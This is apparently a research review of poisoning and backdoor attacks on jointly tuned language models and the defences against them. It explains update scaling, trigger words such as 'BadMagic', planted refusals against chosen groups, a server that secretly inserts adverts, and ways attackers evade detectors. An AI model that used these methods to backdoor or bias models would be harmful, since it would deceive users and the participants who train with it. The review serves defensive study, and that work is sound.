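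The defence comes in three versions. One scores the adapter after every local training step, one scores only the final adapter, and one has each participant train an additional adapter for detection, which never enters the common model. The scores set each participant's weight in the average. In the version with the additional adapter, the weight is $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of local steps that the classifier flags. One flagged step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and five in ten cut it to less than 0.01. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model.

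When three in ten participants were malicious, all three versions brought Llama back to 64% or 65% safe answers, the level it reached without attackers. The additional adapter also restored Qwen to its original 96%, but the other two versions reached only 80% and 75%. Those two versions both scored below 60% for one pairing of datasets, while DnC reached 67%.

In tests on Llama, the version with the additional adapter detected over 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. The other two versions detected at least 97% but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 18% of honest updates, depending on the data and the malicious share. The additional adapter raised the memory needed from 21 to 41 gigabytes and added five minutes to a training run of about two and a half hours.

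*Safe-FedLLM* acknowledges that its classifier transfers poorly between base models, so the server has to train a new one for each model and perhaps for each version of it. The paper also acknowledges that the classifier assumes participants start from the same random adapter as the simulated ones did. The starting adapter matters because the same data would produce a different change in $B$ if $A$ had started with different values.

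The classifier also becomes less precise over the rounds, because the common model moves away from the one in the simulation. The two versions without an additional adapter therefore stop updating the participants' weights after round 20. A participant that behaved well for 20 rounds would keep its weight for the remaining 80, whatever it did. The additional adapter avoids this problem because it does not depend on the common model.

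But that version depends on the participants' cooperation. They train the additional adapter themselves, and the server cannot check that they use the same data for it as for the adapter that enters the common model. The attackers in the experiment used harmful data for both adapters. They also drew on the same datasets as the simulation that produced the classifier's training examples, though not on the same entries. The operator of a real server would have to guess what harmful data an attacker might use. The experiments show that the classifier works very well against attackers who use data similar to its training examples and don't try to evade it.

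### Repairing the model after training

Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the common model after the last round, without changing the aggregation. The server trains the adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own, a mixture of refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. The server can take these examples from an existing dataset, have another language model write them, or have the damaged model write them itself, with a safety reminder added to each harmful request.

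On LMSYS-Chat, with attackers that used the public dataset, repair with examples written by another language model raised the share of safe answers from 26% to 84%, with no loss of helpfulness. Examples written by the damaged model raised it to 73%, and examples from an existing dataset raised it to 44%. The repair worked about equally well after every aggregation rule, with between 82% and 88% safe answers when another model wrote the examples.

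The repaired model was safer than the one that ten honest participants had produced, which gave 66% safe answers. The server would therefore have reason to do this extra training even if it trusted everyone. The training also takes little compute, and it works with secure aggregation because it does not require access to individual updates.

A repair of this kind only fixes faults that the server's operator anticipates. The experiment used plainly harmful requests in both the repair and the test, and the attackers did not plan for the repair. Participants also have the unrepaired model until the last round, which matters if they use it during training.

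### Worse answers from adapters that look normal

In the attacks on refusals, the malicious participants change only their data. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning that changes the adapter itself. It exploits servers that check an adapter's factors $A$ and $B$ separately but don't check their product, which is what changes the model. Suppose again that the factors are single numbers and that honest participants send (1, 1) and (-1, -1), which both have the product 1. A server that checks each factor separately would also accept (1, -1), whose product is -1.

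The federation had ten participants, two of them malicious, and all took part in every round. Dong and colleagues tried three checks on the updates, none of which examined the product of an update's factors. A limit on the size of each factor and a test for unusual directions caught none of the malicious updates, and the third check, FoolsGold, caught 1.2%.

The attack affected the models less uniformly than the paper's summary suggests. The table gives results without and with the attack. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and lower is better.

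| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Answers with malicious content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4 → 6.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4 → 3.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1 → 5.1 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3 → 5.6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 0.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest fall in BLEU as 14.5%, which matches the fall from 0.83 to 0.71 given for LLaMA-13B in the introduction. But in the results, 0.83 is the score of LLaMA-13B under attack and 0.71 is the score of LLaMA-7B under attack. LLaMA-13B's score rose under attack, from 0.77 to 0.83. The largest fall in the results was 25%, for ChatGLM-6B. Because LLaMA-13B's score rose by 0.06 under attack, the fall of 0.09 for LLaMA-7B is weaker evidence of harm than it looks.

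The paper's most striking figure is an 833% increase in the share of poisoned answers about geography and engineering from LLaMA-7B, which rose from 0.81% to 7.56%, or about seven more answers in every hundred. The abstract also mentions increases of over 800% in grammatical errors, but the largest in the results is 240%, for ChatGLM-6B. The better-supported finding is that the share of malicious content rose in all five models, and by two to five percentage points in all but GPT-2. A rise of that size is small enough to escape a casual test but still matters in a model with many users.

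Dong and colleagues suggest that servers also check the product, and warn that this would use up some of the computation that adapters save. The cost is modest if the server compares products without writing them out. The overlap between two participants' products is

$$\langle B_iA_i,\;B_jA_j\rangle = \mathrm{tr}\big[(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both brackets are small square matrices, 16 × 16 for an adapter of rank 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the calculation takes about 2 million multiplications, while writing out a single product takes 268 million. A server could use these overlaps to compute the distances that Krum needs.

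Checking each participant's product $B_iA_i$ isn't enough if the server averages the $B$ and $A$ factors separately. With ten participants, the product of the two averages contains 100 terms of the form $B_iA_j$, and 90 of them combine one participant's $B$ with another's $A$. A malicious factor is therefore also multiplied by honest participants' factors, which produces combinations that no one submitted. Averaging the products directly would avoid these combinations, but the resulting update would have a higher rank.

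Adapters may be easier to poison in this untargeted way than full models. Liang et al. (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness Against Training-Time Attacks?*, find that adapter training is more vulnerable than full fine-tuning to poisoning that lowers general quality, and less vulnerable to backdoors. They did not study federated training.

### A defence that compares groups of updates

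*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, from October 2026, tests a more elaborate defence against malicious adapters. The server represents each update as a point in a hypergraph, where one link can join several points instead of the two in an ordinary graph. This lets the server take account of patterns that involve more than two participants. A neural network passes information along the links and learns to reconstruct the pattern. Updates that do not fit get a low weight in the average.

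The test used two small language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1.2 billion. Five honest and two malicious participants trained them for 50 rounds to sort news articles into four topics, or questions from Yahoo Answers into ten. The attackers kept their adapters close to the common model to avoid detection. The table compares the hypergraph defence with three others, including FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to participants' updates that point the same way as its own. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over all rounds.

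| Defence | News, Qwen | News, Llama | Questions, Qwen | Questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 85.68 | 89.16 | 54.13 | 62.52 |
| FoolsGold | 88.00 | 89.63 | 60.40 | 65.51 |
| FLTrust | 87.47 | 90.23 | 56.54 | 64.64 |
| Hypergraph | 88.95 | 91.44 | 61.12 | 66.54 |

The hypergraph defence was the most accurate in all four cases, by 0.7 to 1.2 points over the next best. On the news task it reduced both attackers' weights to almost zero and kept all five honest participants. MultiKrum included the attackers in some rounds, and FLTrust gave them weights similar to those of honest participants.

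These results don't show how much of the attack's damage the defence prevents, because the comparison includes neither plain averaging nor a run without attackers. The attack may have been weak, with all four defences close to the best achievable accuracy. The tasks are also simple, and accuracy at choosing one of four topics is weak evidence of the quality of free text.

FoolsGold came second in three of the four cases, even though it excluded one of the five honest participants in most rounds of the news task. Excluding a participant hardly lowers average accuracy when its data is similar to everyone else's, but would matter more if its data were unusual.

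### Bias without malice

A participant can also damage the common model unintentionally, through unnoticed prejudices in its data. Zhao, Fang and colleagues studied this problem in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026). They simulated three participants that tuned four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Participants with clean data trained on general instructions, and those with biased data trained on stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and similar subjects.

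The test for bias was CrowS-Pairs, which presents pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one with its opposite. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. The score is the distance from 50%, so a model that prefers the stereotype in 70% of pairs scores 20. The table gives the scores after federated averaging.

| Participants with biased data | LLaMA 3 | Mistral | Phi 3 | Gemma 2 |
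|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24 | 17.75 | 16.67 | 14.35 |
| One of three | 21.06 | 19.79 | 18.82 | 17.52 |
| Two of three | 19.83 | 18.89 | 18.19 | 16.89 |
| Three of three | 20.29 | 18.87 | 17.51 | 17.31 |
| Model before tuning | 19.72 | 18.91 | 17.04 | 15.46 |

One biased participant raised the score by 2 to 3 points compared with three clean participants, a modest change given that every model was already strongly biased before tuning.

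In all four models, one biased participant led to more bias than two or three did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models reconcile conflicting data poorly. The paper gives the averages of three runs but not their spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to chance.

They also report that bias is 5 to 7% higher when every participant holds a mixture of biased and clean data than when some hold only biased data and others only clean data. Their explanation is that the server has more difficulty balancing out many slightly biased updates than a few extreme ones. Their tables show the opposite result for FedAdam, a variant of federated averaging in which the server adapts its step size. With FedAdam, the mixed data led to less bias in all 16 comparisons that the tables allow, across four models, two proportions of biased data and two bias tests.

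As a remedy, the researchers have the server test each participant's model for bias and weight it in proportion to $e^{-\lambda b_i}$, where $b_i$ is the measured bias and $\lambda$ sets how strongly bias reduces the weight. With one biased participant in three, this lowered the bias score of LLaMA 3 from 21.06 to 20.01 and that of Gemma 2 from 17.52 to 15.14. It removed just over a third of the bias the participant had added to LLaMA 3 and about three quarters of the bias added to Gemma 2. The method requires the server to see the individual updates, and it covers only the kinds of bias that the server's tests measure. The server also used part of the two tests that the researchers used to judge the result, which may make the remedy look better than it is.

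### Deliberate bias

Participants can also bias a model on purpose. *LoRA-FL* (2025), an ICML workshop paper, describes an attack on group fairness, meaning equal treatment of groups such as men and women. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, which is 20 points if a model approves 60% of men's applications and 40% of women's. When 10 to 20% of participants were malicious, the attack worsened fairness measures by over 40% without harming accuracy, and it got past robust aggregation rules such as Krum. The attack uses low-rank adapters, but it was tested on tables of personal records, so the result does not directly apply to language models.

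The evidence for language models comes from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025). The paper's attack makes a model refuse harmless requests about a group the attacker has chosen, rather than weakening its existing refusals. The groups tested were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. When refusals of such requests made up 12% of the training data, four open models refused 88 to 91% of requests about the chosen groups but only about 2% of requests on other subjects. When they made up 2% of the data, Llama 2 7B still refused 68% of requests about the chosen groups.

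These figures come from ordinary centralized training. Al Mamun and colleagues report that in a federated version, one malicious participant was enough to make the common model refuse, and that MultiKrum and several newer defences failed to stop the attack. They argue that the attack is hard to notice because a safety-trained model has already been trained to refuse some requests, so extending refusal to a new subject takes only a small change in its weights.

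The bias carried over into applications. With 1% of the data poisoned, a medical chatbot built on such a model refused health questions from patients of a chosen ethnicity, producing a demographic parity gap of 23 points. A CV-screening tool rejected graduates of one university but accepted otherwise identical CVs from another. Ye and colleagues' repair would probably not help much here, because it trains the model in general to refuse harmful requests more often and to answer ordinary ones. It would not correct the new refusals unless the server's examples happened to include the chosen group.

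### Why an update does not reveal intent

A participant that biases the model deliberately can send the same update as one that does so by accident, just as a free-rider can send the same update as a saboteur. Suppose a hospital's old records show that its doctors offered women less pain relief than men. A model trained on those records will learn to do the same. A saboteur that made up identical records and trained on them would send the same update, apart from the randomness in training.

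In their experiment, Zhao and colleagues used data poisoning, the same technique an attacker would use, to create participants without bad intentions for them to study.

An attacker that manipulates more than its data, for instance by changing the training objective to speed up the damage, might leave more traces, but it can choose not to. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack on fairness that stays within normal local training, so a participant could plausibly deny bad intent. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind were easier to detect because they also made the model less accurate. The paper does not test its attack on language models.

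Participants can also make the common model unsafe either by accident or on purpose. *FedDetox* (2026) has participants who don't know their data contain toxic text filter it on their own devices before training. Honest participants benefit from the filter and have no reason to switch it off, but malicious ones can ignore it, so the method helps only with accidental harm.

In practice the server has to judge updates by their effect. It can test each participant's model for bias or unsafe answers and reduce the weight of those whose models do badly, as Zhao and colleagues propose. This limits the damage whatever the motive, though it can penalise honest participants with unusual data. The server's operator could instead ask a suspected participant to correct its data, which an honest hospital would probably want to do. Expelling or fining the participant would require evidence beyond the update,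 such as an inspection of its records, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

### Leaks of other participants' text

Tampering can also harm the other participants' privacy. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2026), Rashid, Dasu and colleagues show that a malicious participant can make the common model memorise more of the others' private text, such as phone numbers and passwords, without help from the server. A participant could reconstruct up to 63% of the sensitive passages by studying the common models it received during training, and up to 71% by also altering certain weights. The attacks worked on Gemma, Llama 2, GPT-2 and BERT. Every participant receives the models from intermediate rounds, which can leak more than the final one.

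## Experiments with backdoors in jointly tuned language models

Anyone can find out whether a chatbot has stopped refusing harmful requests by sending it a few, but a backdoor is harder to detect. If a server tests the shared model on 1,000 questions and none contains the trigger, all 1,000 answers can be unchanged even if the backdoor works every time the trigger appears.

Rare words make good triggers because ordinary text hardly ever contains them. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the embeddings of the trigger words, so scores on ordinary tests barely change.

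### One participant against a next-word predictor

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, attacked a small network with 10 million parameters that predicts the next word, as a phone keyboard does. Each of 83,293 Reddit users counted as one participant, and the server picked 100 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". *BackFed* (2025), a recent benchmark for such attacks, still uses almost the same sentence.

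A backdoored update that counts for one hundredth of the average has little effect, so the attacker makes it a hundred times longer. If $G$ is the current common model and $X$ is the backdoored model the attacker wants, it submits

$$G + 100\,(X - G)$$

Averaging divides the change by 100 and leaves $X$ if the honest updates roughly cancel out, as they tend to do late in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

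One attacker, picked in a single round, made the model give the chosen word almost 100% of the time without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The effect then faded gradually, but even a poorly chosen backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds. Embeddings made up 94% of this model's weights. Participants update only the embeddings of words in their own text, so honest training rarely overwrites a backdoor that depends on an unusual sentence.

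Eight attackers among 80,000 participants achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Far more attackers were needed for a similar effect when they only altered their data. The paper puts the number at 400 in its introduction but at 2.5% of all participants, or about 2,000, in its results.

An update a hundred times longer than normal is easy to spot if the server can see it, and limiting each participant's influence, as some company-run systems do, would weaken the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also trained backdoored models with a penalty for looking unusual. They point out that the attacker doesn't need this penalty under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Krum made their attack stronger, because when it selects the attacker's update, that update doesn't have to outweigh any honest ones.

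### Poisoned examples in honest hands

A backdoor can also enter a federation even when every participant is honest. Companies often tune models on user conversations or third-party datasets, where outsiders can plant poisoned examples. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated ten honest participants that tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B with rank-4 adapters to answer trivia questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of odd tokens such as "cf" and "tq". With 10% of all training examples poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and almost 100%.

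They also varied how widely they spread the poison. The third column below follows from the first two because the participants held similar amounts of data.

| Participants with poisoned data | Poisoned share of their data | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Below 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Above 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Above 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% or more | 6% or more | About 95% |

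Spreading 2% of poison across all participants worked at least about as well as giving twice as much to four of them. This does not show that thinly spread poison beats a few determined attackers, because the affected participants in the first two rows still trained mostly on clean data. A malicious participant could poison half of its data or more and also scale up its update.

To explain how the poison adds up, the study treats the backdoor as a signal that the affected participants all send in the same direction. Honest training pushes in other directions. The strength of the signal is the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio,

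$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P_v\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P_v\Delta\rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the combined update and $P_v\Delta$ is the part of it that lies along the backdoor direction $v$. The researchers estimate $v$ by subtracting the mean update of the clean participants from that of the affected ones. Suppose clean participants send (4, 0) and affected ones send (4, 1). The difference lies entirely in the second number. If two of ten participants are affected, the mean is (4, 0.2) and the ratio is 0.04/16, or 0.0025. With four affected, it is 0.01.

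In this example, doubling the number of affected participants quadruples the ratio, but Zhao, Hu and Liu predict and report a roughly proportional rise until half the participants are affected. Perhaps each affected participant's signal weakens as their number grows, because the shared model learns the backdoor sooner. Beyond one half, the measured ratio falls because too few clean participants remain for a reliable comparison, not because the backdoor weakens. When every participant is affected, nobody can calculate the ratio, although the attack worked best in this case. A server also couldn't use the ratio as a detector, because it would need to know in advance which participants are affected.

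The ratio also changes during training, rising quickly to a peak and then declining, because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on the poisoned examples and has little more to learn from them. From then on, affected participants send much the same updates as clean ones, so a defence that looks for unusual updates has to act early.

Zhao, Hu and Liu tried three such defences. Krum and FreqFed, which converts updates into frequencies and keeps the largest cluster, held the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the participants were affected, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 2%. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before taking a robust average, did not help much. All three failed when more than half the participants were affected, as theory predicts. The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat,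 which is too strong given the results for Krum and FreqFed.

### Filtering the examples before training

Excluding participants is the wrong remedy when all of them hold poisoned data, because it also discards their good data. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the participants remove poisoned examples themselves before the first round.

The method relies on an earlier finding that a backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary question answering, because it maps many different inputs to one output. For each training example, the participant calculates how that example alone would change the $B$ matrix of an adapter in the model's last layer. It breaks these numbers into slow and fast waves, with poisoned examples tending to show up at the slow end, and sorts the examples into clusters. It then sends the server the average of its largest cluster.

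A participant with mostly poisoned data would pick the wrong cluster at this point. The server therefore clusters the averages from all participants, takes the mean of the largest cluster and sends it back. Each participant adds this mean to its own examples, clusters them again and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the mean.

One experiment shows how much the second step matters. Four in ten participants had datasets that were 10% poisoned. The rest had datasets that were 70% poisoned, half of them with one trigger and half with another. The filter found 11% of the poisoned examples without the reference point and 99% with it. The test favoured the filter, because the clean group was larger than either poisoned group. If the two poisoned groups had shared a trigger, they would probably have formed the largest cluster, and the filter would have kept the poisoned examples.

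In one dataset, the filter found every poisoned example when it used $B$, but only 37% when it used $A$. The paper attributes this difference to $A$'s random starting values. A simpler explanation is that before the first round, the gradient for $A$ is zero for every example, clean or poisoned. That gradient is $B^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient for the whole weight matrix, and $B$ starts at zero.

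The main tests used 25 participants, each with 10% of their data poisoned, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger: odd tokens, a fixed sentence, words scattered over the prompt, and questions rewritten in the style of the Bible. The hidden behaviour was an invitation to click on a malicious link. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to almost 100%. The Krum defence left it above 90% in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. *ProtegoFed* reduced it to zero in all 16, and did the same on each of nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

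On completely clean data, the filter lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. It took about 13 seconds to run, roughly 1% of the training time, and training then ran faster because there were fewer examples. But on the smallest model, the reported scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean, although accuracy didn't suffer. The tests with uneven data mainly varied how much poison each participant held, so they provide little evidence about how the filter would treat a hospital whose clean records are unusual.

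ProtegoFed assumes that the server and all participants are honest. The researchers also tested it with malicious participants that skipped the filter and sent false averages. The honest participants still found at least 99% of their poisoned examples. But when 40% of participants were malicious, their updates put the backdoor into the common model, where it worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed on the server brought that rate back to zero.

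The filter alone should be compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only one average from each participant before training and no individual updates afterwards. Adding FreqFed would remove this compatibility.

### Looking for participants that agree too much

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with malicious participants. It starts from the idea that honest participants in a language-model federation differ a lot from one another, while attackers trying to plant the same backdoor send similar updates.

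In each round, the server links two participants if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. It then computes three numbers for each participant: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network. The server looks for a group of more than half the participants with similar numbers, and gives those outside the group no weight in the average.

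In one round of the experiments, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three, and none of the six honest participants had any links. In another, the honest participants were all linked to one another, with five links each. The method separated the groups in both rounds because the honest majority all had the same number of links. It therefore tests whether a participant's position in the network is unusual, and agreement is only one way to be unusual. Two honest hospitals with nearly identical patients could look like colluding attackers if the other participants all differed.

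The experiments used ten participants, up to four of them malicious, and three models with about 7 billion parameters. The attackers poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. Multiplying by 2 ruined the shared model, which began to repeat "2024 2024", so the scaling method from the keyboard experiment is hard to apply here.

The experiments tested five ways of inserting a trigger, such as adding the made-up word "BadMagic" or the phrase "Current year: 2024", and four kinds of hidden behaviour. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models and five triggers.

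| Hidden behaviour | Plain mean, no trigger | Plain mean, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 42 | 41 | 3 | 5 |
| Insults the user | 2 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 1 | 50 | 0 | 3 |
| Misjudges film reviews | 40 | 67 | 40 | 41 |

In the first row, the trigger made no difference, so the attack was not really a backdoor. It weakened the model's refusals in general, as training on harmful answers does. In the last row, success rates under *FedGraph* ranged from 29% to 50%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the method consistently brings them below 10%. But the trigger again made almost no difference once the defence was in place. The attack counts as a success when the model calls a review negative. Many reviews are negative, so the remaining 41% is probably mostly ordinary behaviour.

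For the insult attack on Llama 2, the server caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed caught 23% and excluded about half of the honest ones. Removing the shortest-path number hurt detection most, even though that number was zero for every participant in both rounds described above.

The method is weaker against small groups of attackers. It caught a lone attacker only 30 to 40% of the time, because no other attacker was sending matching updates. Even without a defence, however, a single attacker's average success rate was only 10%. When three attackers used the phrase "Current year: 2024", the server caught 17% of their updates, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, slightly more often than under plain averaging.

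It is unclear how much FedGraph affects ordinary performance. The paper gives a perplexity of 353 for the common model under FedGraph and about 256,000 under plain averaging. A working model of this size would normally have a far lower perplexity on ordinary text, so the measurement may be faulty or the models may have been badly damaged. The paper does not compare these results with those of a federation free of attackers. With 50 participants, the extra computation for FedGraph's comparisons made each round about 20% longer.

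### Tuning without a central server

Some federations have no server, so each participant sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 participants with three neighbours each. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". By the end, its neighbours' models refused such requests 48 to 63% of the time on average, although the neighbours' own training data contained no poisoned examples.

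The attacker had poisoned 15% or 30% of its data, which is about 1% or 2% of all the data in the network. In the study by Zhao, Hu and Liu, a single poisoned participant had almost no effect when poisoned examples made up a similar share of all the data. Two differences probably explain much of the gap. This attacker ignored the adapters it received, so honest training never diluted its backdoor. Each neighbour also averaged only four adapters, so the attacker's adapter made up a quarter of the average.

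In the CHORUS defence, every participant tests the adapters it receives. For the first test, the receiver chooses a random word, such as "Placid", and writes 30 prompts. Each contains two normal questions with answers, a third question that includes "Placid" and is followed by a refusal, and a new question that also includes "Placid". A backdoored adapter is much more likely than a clean one to refuse the new question, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. All receivers of an adapter share their results and reject it if most of them saw refusals on more than a quarter of the prompts.

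The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The receiver uses similar prompts, but with a helpful answer in place of the refusal, and collects phrases that keep appearing in the output. It pools these with the other receivers of the same adapter. For each phrase $y$ it then measures how much an example of the phrase in the prompt raises the probability that a model $\theta$ gives it:

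$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{mean}\big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{with example}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{without})\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability per token. A model that has memorised the phrase already assigns it a high probability, so the example adds little. In one case, the receiver's own adapter gained 1.07 on the attacker's refusal, while the attacker's adapter changed by -0.08. The receiver rejects an adapter if its gain is less than a tenth of the gain of the receiver's own adapter. Stock phrases that are likely under every model would distort this comparison, so the receiver first discards phrases on which its own adapter gains little.

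An adapter has to pass both tests. Participants stop merging adapters from a neighbour that fails twice in a row, and after further failures they test its adapters only once every ten rounds.

| Model and training data | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, CHORUS (%) | Honest adapters rejected (%) | Loss on ordinary text, no defence → CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.236 → 1.238 |
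| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.372 → 1.365 |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.375 → 1.384 |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 1.486 → 1.497 |

The remaining 2% is about the rate at which clean models refuse these requests. CHORUS rejected all of the attacker's adapters in these runs. On Llama 2 with the Alpaca data, the first test alone missed 10% of them and the second alone missed 8%. AlignIns was designed for a server that sees all updates. When Biswas and colleagues adapted it to this setting, it rejected over a third of the honest adapters and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

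Ordinary performance hardly changed, but the running time was 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, mostly because the second test generates a lot of text. CHORUS covers only one kind of backdoor. It recognises refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so it would need different tests for a backdoor that inserts insults or links. It also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest. In the runs with two or three attackers, no honest participant had more than one attacker as a neighbour.

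### A dishonest server

ProtegoFed, FedGraph, Krum, FreqFed and the adapter classifier in *Safe-FedLLM* all depend on an honest server. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) study an attack by the server itself. Their server runs every round correctly but secretly alters the finished model before releasing it, so that certain questions trigger an advertisement, such as one for a particular clinic. The server never sees the participants' data, but it learns enough about the data from their updates to keep the model's other answers nearly as good as before. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tuned for medical, mental-health or legal advice, the advertisement appeared in 90 to 100% of answers to questions meant to trigger it.

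Checking participants cannot prevent this, because the change comes after the last update. Secure aggregation should make the attack harder, but it would also disable FedGraph and every other defence that compares individual updates. CHORUS has no server to corrupt, but each participant shares its adapter with its neighbours, who might learn something about that participant's data in the same way.

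Zhu and colleagues had trouble training with small adapters and used ranks of 512 and 1,024, whereas the other studies used 4 to 32. A smaller adapter reveals less in each update, so the attack may be less effective in a typical federation.

### Comparing the studies

The experiments with dishonest or unwitting participants all used some version of Llama 2 7B. The two studies in which honest participants unknowingly held poisoned data used the odd tokens "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq", while the FedGraph and CHORUS experiments used "BadMagic". The experiments differed much more in who held the poisoned data and how much of it there was.

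| | Zhao, Hu and Liu | ProtegoFed | FedGraph | CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Malicious participants in the main test | None | None | Up to 4 | 1 |
| Poisoned share of all data | 10% | 10% | Up to about 20% | About 1% or 2% |
| Largest model | 7B | 70B | About 7B | 8B |
| Attacker who knows the defence | Not tested | Tested, but the attack failed even without the defence | Discussed, not tested | Tested against one of the two checks |

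These differences make it impossible to rank the defences. FedGraph would probably do little against poison that every participant holds, because it would have no unusual minority to exclude. ProtegoFed cannot make a malicious participant run its filter. A federation that faces both threats would need a defence of each kind, but nobody has tested these two together.

Studies also conflict on whether FreqFed works. In the study by Zhao, Hu and Liu, it stopped the backdoor when up to 40% of participants held poisoned data, but in the FedGraph experiments it failed when 40% of participants were malicious. Differences in the data may explain the conflict. The first study gave every participant a similar mix of questions, while the second gave them texts of different lengths, which makes honest updates harder to group. The attackers in the second study also poisoned far more of their data. No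 experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

The evidence is weakest on attackers who adapt. To try to evade the ProtegoFed filter, the researchers linked one trigger to four different outputs, so that the poisoned examples looked more like ordinary ones. The filter then found only 62% of them, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. This attempt therefore failed, but the experiment doesn't rule out a better way to evade the filter.

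Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that, under FedGraph, attackers who use fewer participants or less poison also do less damage. They don't consider attackers who keep the same number of participants but disguise how similar their updates are. If two attackers start with identical updates and each adds its own random noise half as long as the update, their similarity falls to 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8, which is the threshold for a link. Averaging would partly cancel the noise but not the backdoor. However, attackers without links will still stand out if the honest participants are all linked to one another.

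The experiment on CHORUS was the most demanding because the attacker knew which words its neighbours would use in the first test and trained its adapter to answer normally when it saw them. The neighbours still rejected the adapter in the early rounds. By round 15 it passed the first test with all three neighbours, and only the second test kept it out. Biswas and colleagues ran this experiment once, on one model. They did not try an attacker that also trains against the second test, for example by varying the wording of its refusals so that there is no single phrase to find.

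## What company-run federated systems show about realistic attackers

In most of the poisoning experiments on language models, 10 to 50% of the participants were malicious. A 20% share is two participants in a federation of ten hospitals, but 200,000 in a federation of a million phones. Company-run systems give a better idea of which shares are realistic, although companies publish far more about privacy than about attacks.

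### Google's keyboard

The best-documented case is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, which uses small language models to suggest words and correct typing. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes more than twenty of these models. Each has 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the chatbots in the poisoning experiments. Google trains a separate model for each language and country. The estimated population for each model ranges from 0.83 million phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil.

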